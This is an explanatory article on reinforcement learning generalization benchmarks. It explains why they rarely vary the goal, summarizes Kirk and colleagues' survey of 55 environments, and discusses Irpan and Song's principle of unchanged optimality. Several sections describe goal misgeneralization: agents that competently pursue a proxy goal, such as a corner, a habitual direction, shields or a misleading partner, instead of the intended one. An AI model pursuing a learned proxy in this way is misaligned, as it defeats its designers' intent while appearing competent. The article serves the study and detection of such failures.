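# Why reinforcement learning generalization benchmarks rarely vary the goal, and what their scores therefore miss

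## What a generalization score measures, and three ways a goal can vary

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step, the agent observes some or all of the environment's state and takes an action. The state then changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write it as π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. An episode runs from a starting state to some end point, and its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return.

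A generalization benchmark measures how well a policy learned in some situations works in others. For years, researchers rarely measured this. They trained an agent on a video game or a simulated robot and then scored it on the same one. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) noted in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that agents that had mastered ten levels of a game often failed at the eleventh. To address this, they borrowed the practice of using separate training and test sets from supervised learning. The agent trains on one set of levels and is scored on another, where a level is one instance of an environment, such as one maze layout.

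A generalization score can reveal that an agent has memorized its training levels. It is much less likely to reveal that an agent has robustly learned to do the wrong thing, because benchmark designers change other features from level to level but rarely the goal.

### Contexts, and the four things they can change

The usual formal framework is the contextual Markov decision process (contextual MDP). An ordinary MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward rule and a distribution of starting states. The contextual version adds a context. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition in which the environment draws a context at the start of each episode and holds it constant until the end. The context determines everything about the level except which actions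 are available. It may be a random seed from which a program generates the whole level, or a list of meaningful parameters such as friction and camera angle.

A context can change four things, all of which appear in Kirk and colleagues' example of self-driving cars. A different city changes the starting state, which includes the layout. Different weather or light changes the observation, which is how a given state looks to the agent. A different road surface changes the dynamics, so the same turn of the wheel has a different effect. A different destination changes the reward.

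Moving a rewarded object is a change of layout, but it is easy to mistake for a change of reward rule, which would mean rewarding something else. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) trained agents in a small grid of four rooms, where the starting state determines the doorways, the agent's position and direction, and the goal's position. The goal therefore moves from level to level, but the agent is always rewarded for reaching it.

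*Before We Adapt* (2026) describes most work on the subject as still fitting this frame, with methods differing mainly in how they use the context and whether the agent observes it or must infer it. Many such studies deliberately keep the reward rule constant. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), for instance, each context changes physical properties such as gravity or friction, the agent never sees the context directly, and the reward function is the same in every context.

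### The zero-shot test and the generalization gap

Zero-shot generalization is performance on new levels with no further training on them. Some earlier tests were less strict. A benchmark built on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, for example, allowed an agent a million steps of fine-tuning on the test levels. In a zero-shot test, an agent with a memory may still adjust its behaviour within an episode, but nothing it learns there carries over to the next.

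Cobbe and colleagues applied the protocol to CoinRun, a platform game they designed. The agent starts at the far left, a coin lies at the far right, and only collecting the coin earns a reward. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, plus one agent on an unlimited supply, and averaged each final score over 10,000 episodes. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and some gap remained even at 16,000.

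That shortfall is the generalization gap. Kirk and colleagues define it for a policy π as

GenGap(π) = R(π, training levels) − R(π, test levels),

where R is the average return over the levels in question. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, give nearly the same formula, with the average over a finite sample of training levels on the left and the average over the whole distribution on the right. They assume that the training and test levels come from the same distribution, as Cobbe and colleagues also do. Under that assumption the gap measures how far the agent has fitted itself to the particular levels it happened to see. If every level in the distribution has its coin at the right-hand end, though, so does every test level.

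The gap also has a more familiar weakness. Kirk and colleagues warn that a policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of zero, since it does equally badly everywhere. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the Procgen suite of arcade-style games with generated levels, reports that some of its games show a small gap only because agents play them poorly in both training and testing. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend the gap as a supplement to the test score, not a replacement for it.

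### Two ways to fail on a new level

An agent can do badly on new levels in two ways. In a capability failure, it no longer acts competently towards any goal, and gets stuck, wanders or dies. In goal misgeneralization, it stays competent but pursues a proxy goal instead of the true goal. The true goal is what the designer intends and what earns reward. A proxy goal leads to nearly the same behaviour on the training levels, but to different behaviour on some others.

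Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a policy that has learned to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal in a small grid. If the goal is moved and the policy still walks reliably to the old spot, it has misgeneralized its goal. If the start is moved instead, a policy that had memorized one path gets stuck. Their formal definition compares how well a goal-seeking agent and a policy with no goal would each explain the path. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. If it could not have reached the moved goal anyway, they count the case as a capability failure. Both accounts are about behaviour and don't require the agent to contain an inner representation of a goal.

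Shah and colleagues show both failures in the same agent. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode, and during training it can follow a partner that knows the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. With the view normal but a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the partner skilfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, so here the competent failure led to the lower score.

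### A coin in a T-shaped maze

A toy example shows why these failures are hard to distinguish using an ordinary score. A corridor leads to a junction with left and right arms, and a coin lies at the end of one arm. The agent gets a reward of 1 for touching the coin and 0 for everything else. The episode ends when the agent reaches the end of either arm. Levels differ in corridor length and wall colour, but in training the coin is always on the right.

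Suppose two policies solve every training level, one by going to the coin and the other by going right. Both score 1.0 in training and 1.0 on new levels of the same kind, so each has a generalization gap of zero, which is perfect generalization by the standard measure.

Now suppose the test levels place the coin left or right with equal probability. "Go to the coin" still scores 1.0, and "go right" drops to 0.5. But an agent that wanders at random also ends up in the correct arm half the time, so it scores 0.5 too. The table adds two agents that were competent in training but break down on the random-coin levels, one by wandering and one by freezing.

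| Behaviour | Training levels (coin right) | New levels, coin right | New levels, coin random | Of those, levels with the coin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the coin | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Goes right | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wanders everywhere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Competent, then wanders when the coin is random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Competent, then freezes when the coin is random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

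The training score is enough to identify the agent that wanders everywhere, because that agent never reached 1.0. But it can't be used to distinguish the agent that learned the task but has no working goal in the test from the "go right" agent, which has a wrong goal. Both have the same training score, the same test score and the same gap of 0.5.

Looking only at levels with the coin on the left helps somewhat. These are separating levels, on which pursuing the proxy goal earns clearly less than pursuing the true goal. The "go right" agent scores 0 there and the wanderer scores 0.5, but the frozen agent also scores 0. A record of where each agent went distinguishes the two that score 0. An agent that reaches the end of the right arm in every episode, through corridors of every length and wherever the coin is, is competent but pursues the wrong goal.

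Some experimenters now keep such records. In their tests with relocated coins, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would run into an invisible coin, because a policy that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident. That rate serves the same purpose as the 0.5 in the toy maze. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, go further and do without the score. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one such goal and the rest on two in succession. The researchers then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. For each episode they recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps. Recording "neither" separately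 keeps incompetence from being confused with a preference for the wrong object.

Each agent's choices were mostly consistent across pairs of objects. For each agent, Brown and Young assigned every object a single number, fitted these numbers on three quarters of the pairs, and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, even though training had not rewarded consistency between such pairs. The mazes are tiny and the measure counts only which object an agent prefers, not how strongly, so the result may not carry over to richer environments. But it suggests that the question of which goal an agent pursues on an unfamiliar level can have a definite answer.

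### Three senses of "varying the goal"

Varying the goal in a benchmark can mean three things, each of which tests a different ability.

1. The reward rule changes from level to level, and the agent is told.
2. The reward rule changes from level to level, and the agent must find out.
3. The reward rule stays the same, but the test levels separate the rewarded thing from features that accompanied it in training.

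**The agent is told the goal.** In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy takes a goal g as an extra input, so π(a|s) becomes π(a|s, g), and the reward function also depends on g. In *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the goal is a state to reach, and the reward is 0 until the agent comes within a small distance of it, then 1. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that most work of this kind specifies the goals in advance, although some agents generate their own. The goal input can also be more abstract. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2025) describes methods in which the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state and the agent receives the weights, so one trained system can attempt a task it has never practised. In the T-maze, one arm might hold a coin and the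 other a gem, and the input would include the word "coin" or "gem".

It is almost logically necessary to announce the goal in some way if one policy is to do well on all the levels without trial and error. A policy cannot fetch the gem on Tuesdays without some sign that it is Tuesday, and Irpan and Song make it a rule of benchmark design that a policy should get all the information it needs to choose the best action. But a test that announces the goal can still miss an agent that has learned the wrong one. If the coin is on the right whenever the word is "coin", and the gem is on the left whenever the word is "gem", an agent can learn to read the two words as directions. It will then score perfectly on every new level that keeps the pattern.

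**The agent must find out the goal.** Meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to learn new tasks quickly, studies this case. Beck and colleagues describe it as a contextual MDP in which the agent doesn't see the context. The hidden context includes the reward function, so the agent has to infer the goal from the rewards it collects. In their illustration, the goal lies somewhere on a circle around the agent's starting point, and the agent has a few episodes to find it and then go straight there. A low score here may mean that the agent learned a proxy goal, but it may also mean that the agent explored badly, drew the wrong inference from what it found, or knew where to go and couldn't get there. The zero-shot protocol also rules out practice over several episodes, so under that protocol the agent would have to find the goal within one.

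**The rewarded thing is separated from what usually accompanies it.** The reward function stays the same in this case. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a mouse in a maze with cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal, "go to the cheese", and the proxy goal, "go to the corner", are two reward functions over the same set of levels, and the mouse's reward always follows the true goal. When the cheese is in the corner, the best policy for the proxy is also the best policy for the true goal, so these levels provide no training signal against the proxy. When the cheese is elsewhere, the two goals require different routes. The T-maze with its random coin is the same kind of test.

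This third kind of variation, separation, tests goal misgeneralization most directly. Langosco and colleagues list two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the true goal in training but diverges from it in the test. Separation deliberately creates the second condition. The agent has no new instruction to interpret or reward rule to discover, and the best policy for the true goal, "go to the coin", stays the same. If the agent can still find its way around but goes to the empty corner, the goal it learned is the most likely explanation.

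Such an agent has arguably made no mistake. If the coin was on the right in every training level, "right" explains the rewards as well as "coin" does, and only the designer knows which was meant. Langosco and colleagues largely grant this for their own coin and maze tests. Where training leaves the goal open, they say, the outcome depends on the system's inductive biases, which are the built-in tendencies of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others. A test by separation therefore measures those biases together with the coverage of the training levels. A bad result still means that the agent didn't pursue the goal the designer wanted, but it needn't mean that the learning algorithm malfunctioned.

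The objection also doesn't cover every case. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid where it receives a reward of 1 for eating an apple and -1 for colliding with a monster. Shields give no reward but protect against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and test episodes lasted 200, long enough for the agent to destroy most of them. With most monsters gone, the agent kept gathering shields at the expense of apples, even though in training it had been rewarded for eating apples and never for collecting shields. Training contained the information needed to distinguish the two goals, but a policy that made little use of it still did well enough. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

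The three senses can also occur together. In the game of the coloured spheres, the correct order changes every episode and the agent has to discover it, so this is a hidden reward change. Thousands of new orders with a reliable partner would never have exposed the agent's habit of following its partner. Swapping in a partner that led the wrong way exposed the habit without changing the reward rule. A benchmark that varies its reward rule on every level can therefore still miss a proxy goal. Moving only a coin can reveal one, even though a classification by context would count this as a layout change.

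## A survey of 55 environments: how often the reward changes

The best available evidence on how often benchmarks vary the goal is a count by Kirk and colleagues, in a survey they posted in 2021 and published in revised form in January 2023. They listed 55 environments that researchers could use to test zero-shot generalization, and marked which of the four things a context can change (state, observation, dynamics and reward) differ between each environment's levels. They aimed to be fairly exhaustive, but left out multi-agent problems and any method that needs extra training or data from the test levels, which excludes much of meta-reinforcement learning.

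| What changes between levels | Environments, according to the survey's text | Rows in the survey's table | Rows where nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| State, including layout | 42 | 43 | 9 |
| Observation | 29 | 29 | 10 |
| Reward | 20 | 21 | 0 |
| Dynamics | 19 | 19 | 1 |

The survey's text and table disagree slightly. The text gives 34 environments with more than one kind of change, while the table has 35, and the text's categories add up to 54 environments rather than 55. If the text omitted one row that varies state and reward, that would explain every discrepancy. The difference hardly matters, since 36% of environments vary the reward according to the text and 38% according to the table. The figures below use the table as published in the journal. In that table, RWRL, a suite that imitates the difficulties of real-world control, is the only environment that varies dynamics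 alone. The Distracting Control Suite, which adds visual distractions to simulated control tasks, varies only observation.

### About a third vary the reward, but never on its own

More than a third of these environments can change the reward rule, slightly more than can change the dynamics. The claim that benchmarks rarely vary the reward is therefore wrong if it means that the rule is almost always fixed, but the count does support a narrower claim.

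In all 21 environments where the reward varies, the starting state varies too, and in 13 of them so does the appearance, the physics or both. When an agent fails on a level with a new reward rule and a new layout, the score alone doesn't show which of the two caused the failure. Ten environments vary only the appearance, but none vary only the reward. Researchers may still be able to test reward changes separately, because 18 of the 21 let them set at least some factors directly, and in some of those they may be able to keep the layout fixed.

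Kirk and colleagues put a dagger beside environments that were not designed as zero-shot tests but could be adapted for that use. Seven of the 21 environments that vary the reward have a dagger, compared with three of the other 34. Of the 45 environments designed for zero-shot testing, 14 (31%) vary the reward.

The survey defines a benchmark as an environment plus an evaluation protocol, which specifies the training and test levels. Its table describes only environments, so a mark for reward means that the reward rule can differ between levels, not that the usual test includes reward rules that weren't used in training. An environment with twenty instructions could use all twenty in both training and testing, in new rooms each time, and still get the mark. At most a third of the benchmarks on this list therefore test new reward rules.

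Reward variation is rarer in researchers' experiments than in the environments themselves. Kirk and colleagues also classified methods for improving generalization by the kind of variation their inventors tested them on. More than 25 of the named methods were tested on changed observations, but only eight on changed rewards. Of those eight, five adapt during the test, two use language to convey the goal, and one is a planning method that did very well on the Procgen games but less well on the robot tasks of Meta-World, where the reward changes. This helps explain why Kirk and colleagues call reward variation "very under-studied" in their conclusion, even though a third of the environments offer it.

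Benchmarks rarely vary the reward, partly for practical reasons. Redrawing a scene or rearranging its objects is usually easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. If the reward changes, the designer also has to specify the goal so that one policy can still be best on every level. Some applications give little reason to change the reward. When engineers train a robot in simulation and then use it in reality, the physics, the appearance and the starting state all change, but the task generally stays the same. A changing reward also makes scores harder to interpret, because the generalization gap may mean very little if the reward functions in training and testing aren't comparable.

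### How the agent learns which reward applies

The survey's mark for reward doesn't distinguish agents that are told the goal from agents that have to discover it. Its other labels and comments, together with the known purpose of Alchemy, an environment for meta-reinforcement learning, allow a rough sorting. This sorting is an interpretation, and Kirk and colleagues did not make it themselves.

| How the agent learns the reward rule | Environments |
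|---|---|
| Through language | BabyAI, Crafting gridworld, ParamGen, RLBench, RTFM, WordCraft, XLand |
| By finding out, at least in common uses | Alchemy, MDP Playground, Meta-World |
| Not clear from the labels | CARL, CausalWorld, Construction, DACBench, DM-Memory, Jericho, KitchenShift, Malmo, NaturalEnvs CV, OffRoadBenchmark, TextWorld |

The top row is the most certain because the survey labels exactly seven environments as language-conditioned, meaning the policy receives language as part of its input, and all seven vary the reward. MDP Playground is in the middle row because, as Kirk and colleagues note, it has no way to describe a changed reward function to the agent. Meta-World is there because researchers use it for meta-learning, although they could also tell the agent which task it faces. In several of the remaining eleven environments, the agent can probably work out the goal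 from the scene or the game's text, but the survey's labels aren't enough to confirm this.

The table does not count any environment as an example of separation, because moving the coin without changing the reward rule earns a mark for state, not for reward. Forty-three environments have that mark, and the table does not distinguish those whose test levels break a link that held throughout training from those that only rearrange objects. The survey is therefore good evidence about how often reward functions vary, but much poorer evidence about how often benchmarks could expose a proxy goal.

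### Why levels from a single seed limit the test

In 21 of the 55 environments, a program generates at least part of each level from a random seed, a technique called procedural content generation. For 11 of these, the table lists no other way to control the levels. Kirk and colleagues criticize this design because a single seed determines many things at once, such as where the walls go, which enemies appear and what the background looks like. A researcher therefore can't change one of them and keep the rest of the level the same.

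The only meaningful choice left is how many levels to train on. Researchers could train on one level and test on the full range, but Kirk and colleagues found no purely seed-based environment used this way, probably because the test would be too hard. Training on a small set, such as 200 levels in Procgen, can show whether the agent has overfitted to those levels. Researchers can also train on every seed except a few held back for testing, which is common with MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, and with NLE, which is based on the dungeon game *NetHack*. Kirk and colleagues regard this as a weak test of generalization that checks for little beyond memorization. They still think it should be the standard protocol for reinforcement learning in general, because it matches more real-world uses than scoring an agent on the environment it trained on. To measure a specific kind of generalization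 in these environments, researchers would have to label the generated levels or modify the generator to expose its parameters.

Environments with adjustable factors allow more precise tests. In the survey's example, an agent trains on some levels where friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and on others where gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1. A test level then sets both to 0.5. The agent has trained on each value but never on both together. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation and present it as a test of whether an agent can recombine what it has learned.

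The same structure can test for a proxy goal. Suppose the coin in the T-shaped maze is on the right when the walls are green and on the left when they are blue. An agent that goes to the coin and one that turns according to wall colour both score 1.0. On test levels that swap the colours, the first still scores 1.0 and the second scores 0. A researcher who can set wall colour and coin position separately can build this test easily. It is nearly impossible to build with seeds alone, because training and test levels come from the same generator and share its regularities. If the generator always pairs green walls with a coin on the right, no seed will produce a level that distinguishes the two agents. If it chooses colour and position independently, the pairing won't hold in training either, except by chance in a small set of levels.

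Kirk and colleagues say random generation is often the only good way to get a large variety of layouts, so their survey recommends combining it with manual control. In Obstacle Tower, a 3D game, a program generates the floor plans while the researcher controls the visual features. In MiniHack, which builds on the *NetHack* environment, researchers can write out a whole level in a description language or specify part of it and let the generator fill in the rest. This combination seems clearly the right design for testing goals, because the generator supplies the variety that makes an agent competent and the manual controls let the experimenter break one correlation at a time.

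### More reward variation, and more than one score

Kirk and colleagues ask for new benchmarks that vary the reward function. They expect future systems to handle many related tasks, because training one general system is more efficient than training a separate one for each task, and they expect such a system to face goals it never trained on. They want benchmarks to go beyond simple goals such as reaching a target state, and mention natural language as a promising way to specify goals. They say there is probably a trade-off between specifications that a policy can easily learn from and those that are useful in practice. Some new benchmarks need no new software, because researchers can create them by choosing different training and test levels in an existing environment.

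They also consider inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers the reward function from human demonstrations and the agent then trains on it. The inferred function has to be right on levels the demonstrators never visited, and the policy then has to generalize too, so a proxy goal could enter at either stage. If the demonstrators always walked right to reach the coin, the inferred function may reward walking right, and an agent that learns it perfectly will still do the wrong thing.

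More reward variation wouldn't be enough to catch proxy goals, though. Kirk and colleagues note that current work mostly handles varying rewards by giving the policy a description of the goal, and an agent can still learn to read the word "coin" as a direction. Their advice about scoring is more helpful. Researchers usually report only average test performance. The survey recommends reporting performance on several test sets, each for a different type of generalization, and comparing methods on radar plots, which show one score along each spoke. As a start, it suggests splitting test sets by what varies and by whether the values are inside or outside the training range. Kirk and colleagues concede that very few environments can support this and even those would need extra work.

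The survey doesn't propose a test set made of separating levels, but one would fit its scheme well. In the T-maze, it would split the "go right" agent's score of 0.5 into 1.0 on levels with the reward on the right and 0 on levels with it on the left. A poor score on a test set that varies the reward would still need careful interpretation, because an agent that fails to fetch an object it has never seen may not have a proxy goal. The survey ranks generalization tasks by difficulty and places unseen values of an unordered factor, such as a new kind of object, at the hardest end. According to the survey, there is no reason to expect standard methods to handle entirely unseen values.

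### Reviews and benchmarks since 2023

The main later reviews classify the field differently and offer no equivalent count. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorts methods by which part of the decision problem they modify, such as observations, dynamics or rewards. Each kind of modification has a corresponding test, in which the tester applies it while a trained policy runs. The policy in Korkmaz's definitions takes states, not rewards, as input, so changing the rewards during a test changes the score but not the agent's behavior.

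*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a much larger review, began with 2,183 papers and selected over 200 environments for close analysis. Its seven dimensions include the reward, but only how frequent and fine-grained the signal is and where it comes from, not whether it changes between training and testing. The review also defines a task differently from Kirk and colleagues. It defines the environment as its states, actions and dynamics, and the task as the reward function, the starting states, the discount factor and the time limit. Moving the coin therefore creates a new task under this definition, while under Kirk and colleagues' definition it changes the state but not the reward. A future count of benchmarks that "vary the task" could be far higher than 21 in 55 even if benchmark design stayed the same.

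Two shorter discussions from 2025 stay closer to the original scheme. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* briefly reviews 16 works, of which eight vary states and five vary reward functions, goals or tasks. That is again about a third, but the works are only examples, and none is later than 2022. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* introduces a benchmark for agents that balance several objectives and describes it using Kirk and colleagues' four categories. The benchmark focuses on state and dynamics, on the grounds that learning to trade off conflicting objectives already involves adapting to different reward functions.

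*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 earlier benchmarks, datasets and policy papers for instruction-following robots by what each one varied. The parallel with reinforcement learning is loose, because many of the policies learn from recorded demonstrations rather than rewards. Twelve of the 15 move objects to new positions. Only three include either of two tests that come close to changing the goal alone: asking for a different object already in the scene ("pick knife" instead of "pick carrot", with both on the table), or asking the robot to put the same object somewhere else. The first test can expose a robot that grabs the carrot out of habit. The true figure may be higher than three, because the comparison omits some kinds of change, including new verbs such as "rotate" in place of "pick". Seven of the 15 introduce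 entirely new objects, but that changes the picture, the instruction and the required movement at once.

*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers more recent research on agents that must find out the goal. These agents learn a new task from their recent history without any change to the network's parameters. That history can span several episodes, which puts many of these tests outside the zero-shot protocol. One early test used bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. A standard bandit has no layout or physics to change, so tasks differ in their payoffs. The experimenters chose new payoffs on which the best policies from training would do badly, and the agents still did almost as well as standard bandit algorithms. Moeini and colleagues contrast this with earlier systems, which may have only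 identified the most similar training task and acted as if they were still in it. Such an agent would competently pursue an old goal on a new level.

One recent benchmark does what none of the 55 environments did. Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *Building2Building*, simulate heating and cooling in 6,000 buildings, and one of their four test settings keeps the building and its controls fixed and changes only the reward function. The reward at each step is

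r = −D/τ₁ − wE/τ₂,

where D is the mean squared difference between actual and target temperatures, E is energy use per square metre, w is the weight on saving energy, and τ₁ and τ₂ are scaling constants. The weight is either 0 or 0.5. The target is a constant 21°C, a schedule that depends on whether anyone is in the room, or a random sequence, which makes six tasks in all. Where the target varies, the agent can observe it, but the weight on energy is not among the listed observations.

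The random targets resemble a test by separation. People tend to occupy buildings at regular hours, so an agent trained on the occupancy schedule could learn to heat by the clock and earn about the same reward as one that follows the target. Taboga and colleagues include random targets to make the task harder, and note that doing so removes the correlation between the target and the time of day or day of the week. If an agent trained on the occupancy schedule still heated the building every weekday morning when given random targets, the temperature record would reveal its proxy goal.

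## The rule that one policy should be best on every level

Varying the reward takes extra design work because of a rule that Irpan and Song proposed in 2019, the principle of unchanged optimality. It requires that some single policy be optimal on every level of a benchmark, in training and testing alike. If θ stands for a level's context and R_θ(π) for the return of policy π on that level, there should be a policy π* such that

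R_θ(π*) = max over π of R_θ(π), for every θ.

The argument for this informal principle starts from image classification. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after someone mirrors it or changes its brightness, and no picture has both "dog" and "cat" as its correct label. One function can therefore give the best answer for every picture, and so also the best average. Researchers in supervised learning take the existence of this function for granted, and the practical problem is to find it. In reinforcement learning, a policy that is best on every level may not exist, because two levels that look the same to the agent may require different actions.

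Many benchmarks easily satisfy this rule. New background textures in CoinRun don't change the best policy. If a simulated robot task randomizes only the starting position, the best policy for the task as a whole is also the best for each random seed.

Irpan and Song use hidden gravity as an example of how the rule can fail. In many simulated robot tasks, the agent observes only the position and velocity of each joint. Gravity affects acceleration, which the agent can't determine from a single snapshot of velocities. If weak and strong gravity require different actions, a policy that chooses its action from the current snapshot alone can't be best under both. Some policy still has the highest average return, and Irpan and Song accept that this may be enough for an engineer who just wants a robust robot, but they object to what the benchmark then measures.

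### A red button and a blue button

Suppose an agent may press either a red button or a blue one, after which the episode ends. On half the levels red pays 1 and blue pays 0, on the other half it is the reverse, and nothing the agent can observe distinguishes the two kinds. A policy that presses red with probability q scores q on the first kind and 1 − q on the second, so its average is

0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5,

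whatever q is. Always pressing red is the best policy on half the levels and the worst on the rest. Now add a lamp that shines in the colour that pays. "Press the colour of the lamp" scores 1.0 on every level.

Without the lamp, no agent can do better than 0.5. The agent that always turned right in the T-shaped maze also scored 0.5 on levels with a randomly placed coin, but a better policy could have scored higher there. An unannounced change of reward looks like an unfair test because a low score may not indicate any fault in the agent.

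The generalization gap becomes misleading too. Suppose each level has its own wallpaper, unrelated to which button gives the reward. An agent trained on twenty levels can memorize the right button for each wallpaper and score 1.0, then fall to 0.5 on new levels. If it trains on far more levels than its network can memorize, it scores about 0.5 on both sets, and the gap closes although the agent has learned nothing useful. Irpan and Song describe the same pattern more generally. When levels have conflicting best policies, training can fit a few levels, but as the number of levels grows, it moves towards a compromise policy that performs poorly. They conclude that such a benchmark becomes more like a test of memorization.

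Without a cue, the best policy also depends on how often each case occurs. If pressing red is rewarded on 80% of training levels, always pressing it is optimal there and scores 0.8, but it scores only 0.2 if the test reverses the proportions. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a self-driving car on roads where ice is rare and hard to spot. Training that favours difficult levels will include too much ice, and the car may learn to drive very slowly in fair weather. They show that this problem disappears when the agent can tell from its observations which case it is in, provided training includes every case that occurs in use. With the lamp on, the best policy is the same whether red is rewarded on 80% of levels or 50%.

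Hidden differences don't always reduce an agent's return so much. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) analyses an agent that must enter a target circle without knowing which of several circles is the target. If the circles are far apart, the agent has to visit them in turn, and its average return can be arbitrarily worse than that of an agent that knows the target. If they overlap, it can go straight to the overlap and lose very little return. The two buttons are an extreme case of circles that don't overlap. Small changes in friction are probably more like overlapping circles, since one careful way of walking may suit several floors. That would help explain why researchers tolerate hidden physics more readily than hidden goals.

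### Give the agent the information, or a memory

One repair is to add the context θ to the agent's input, so that π(a|s) becomes π(a|s, θ). A single policy can then be best on every level, because it can choose actions based on θ. *CARL* (2021), a benchmark that varies features such as gravity, provides the context by default and lets researchers hide it. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) formally assumes that the agent sees the full context, which may change either the physics or the reward.

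The repair ensures that a best policy exists, but training may still not find it. In the pendulum experiments in *Contextualize Me* (2022), agents given every available context feature as input often failed to learn a meaningful policy. Irpan and Song themselves call this repair impractical. The exact friction of every joint is available in a simulator but usually not on a real robot.

The other repair is memory, which lets the agent infer the context from what has happened so far. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used both repairs to train a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 physical parameters, including the masses of the arm's parts, the puck's friction and the height of the table. The policy received its goal, the target position, as an input, but had to infer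 the physics from how the arm and puck had responded to its earlier actions. It did this with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The policy performed about as well on the real arm as in simulation, without any training on the real arm.

Memory helps only if the agent gets evidence while it can still act on it. Memory is useless in the original example because the first press ends the episode. Suppose instead that a wrong press only wastes one step. An agent with memory can then press red, and press blue if red gave no reward. It always gets the reward, but one step late on half the levels, so its average discounted return is 0.5 + 0.5γ, or 0.95 when γ is 0.9. An agent that can see the lamp gets 1.0.

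Irpan and Song point out that both repairs also make algorithms harder to compare, because an agent that receives θ and one that receives its own history choose from different sets of possible policies.

Adding the context to the input also makes it less clear whether the reward is fixed or varies. With the lamp, the same rule applies on every level, giving a reward of 1 for pressing the button that matches the lamp. The same ambiguity arises in XLand, a 3D world in which agents receive a description of their goal. Kirk and colleagues list it among the environments whose reward varies, while Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues (2022), in *Avalon*, describe it as having a single reward function across tasks. Both descriptions are reasonable. The first treats the goal as selecting a reward function, and the second treats it as an input to a larger reward function.

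### Moving a visible coin satisfies the rule

The principle is about what the agent can find out, whichever part of the level changes. The table shows the best average score any policy could reach in four small tests, each with two equally likely cases and a single choice.

| What changes | The agent can see the difference | The agent can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | The coin is in plain view in one arm: 1.0 | The coin is behind one of two identical closed doors: 0.5 |
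| Reward rule | A lamp shows which button pays: 1.0 | There is no lamp: 0.5 |

The principle can still hold when the reward rule changes, and some layout changes break it. Moving a visible coin satisfies the principle because "go to the coin" remains the best policy wherever the coin is. Designers therefore can't use the principle to justify leaving out levels where the coin is away from the right-hand side. These levels are as fair as any others in the benchmark, and by Jiang and colleagues' reasoning, designers can include them in training in any proportion without changing the best policy.

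The principle also doesn't require levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy. It requires only that some policy be best on every level. If every coin in the benchmark is on the right, "go to the coin" and "go right" both meet that condition. Irpan and Song stress that even when the principle holds, a policy with the highest possible training return may fall short on the full set of levels. They don't apply this to proxy goals, but a benchmark can satisfy their principle and still fail to reveal one.

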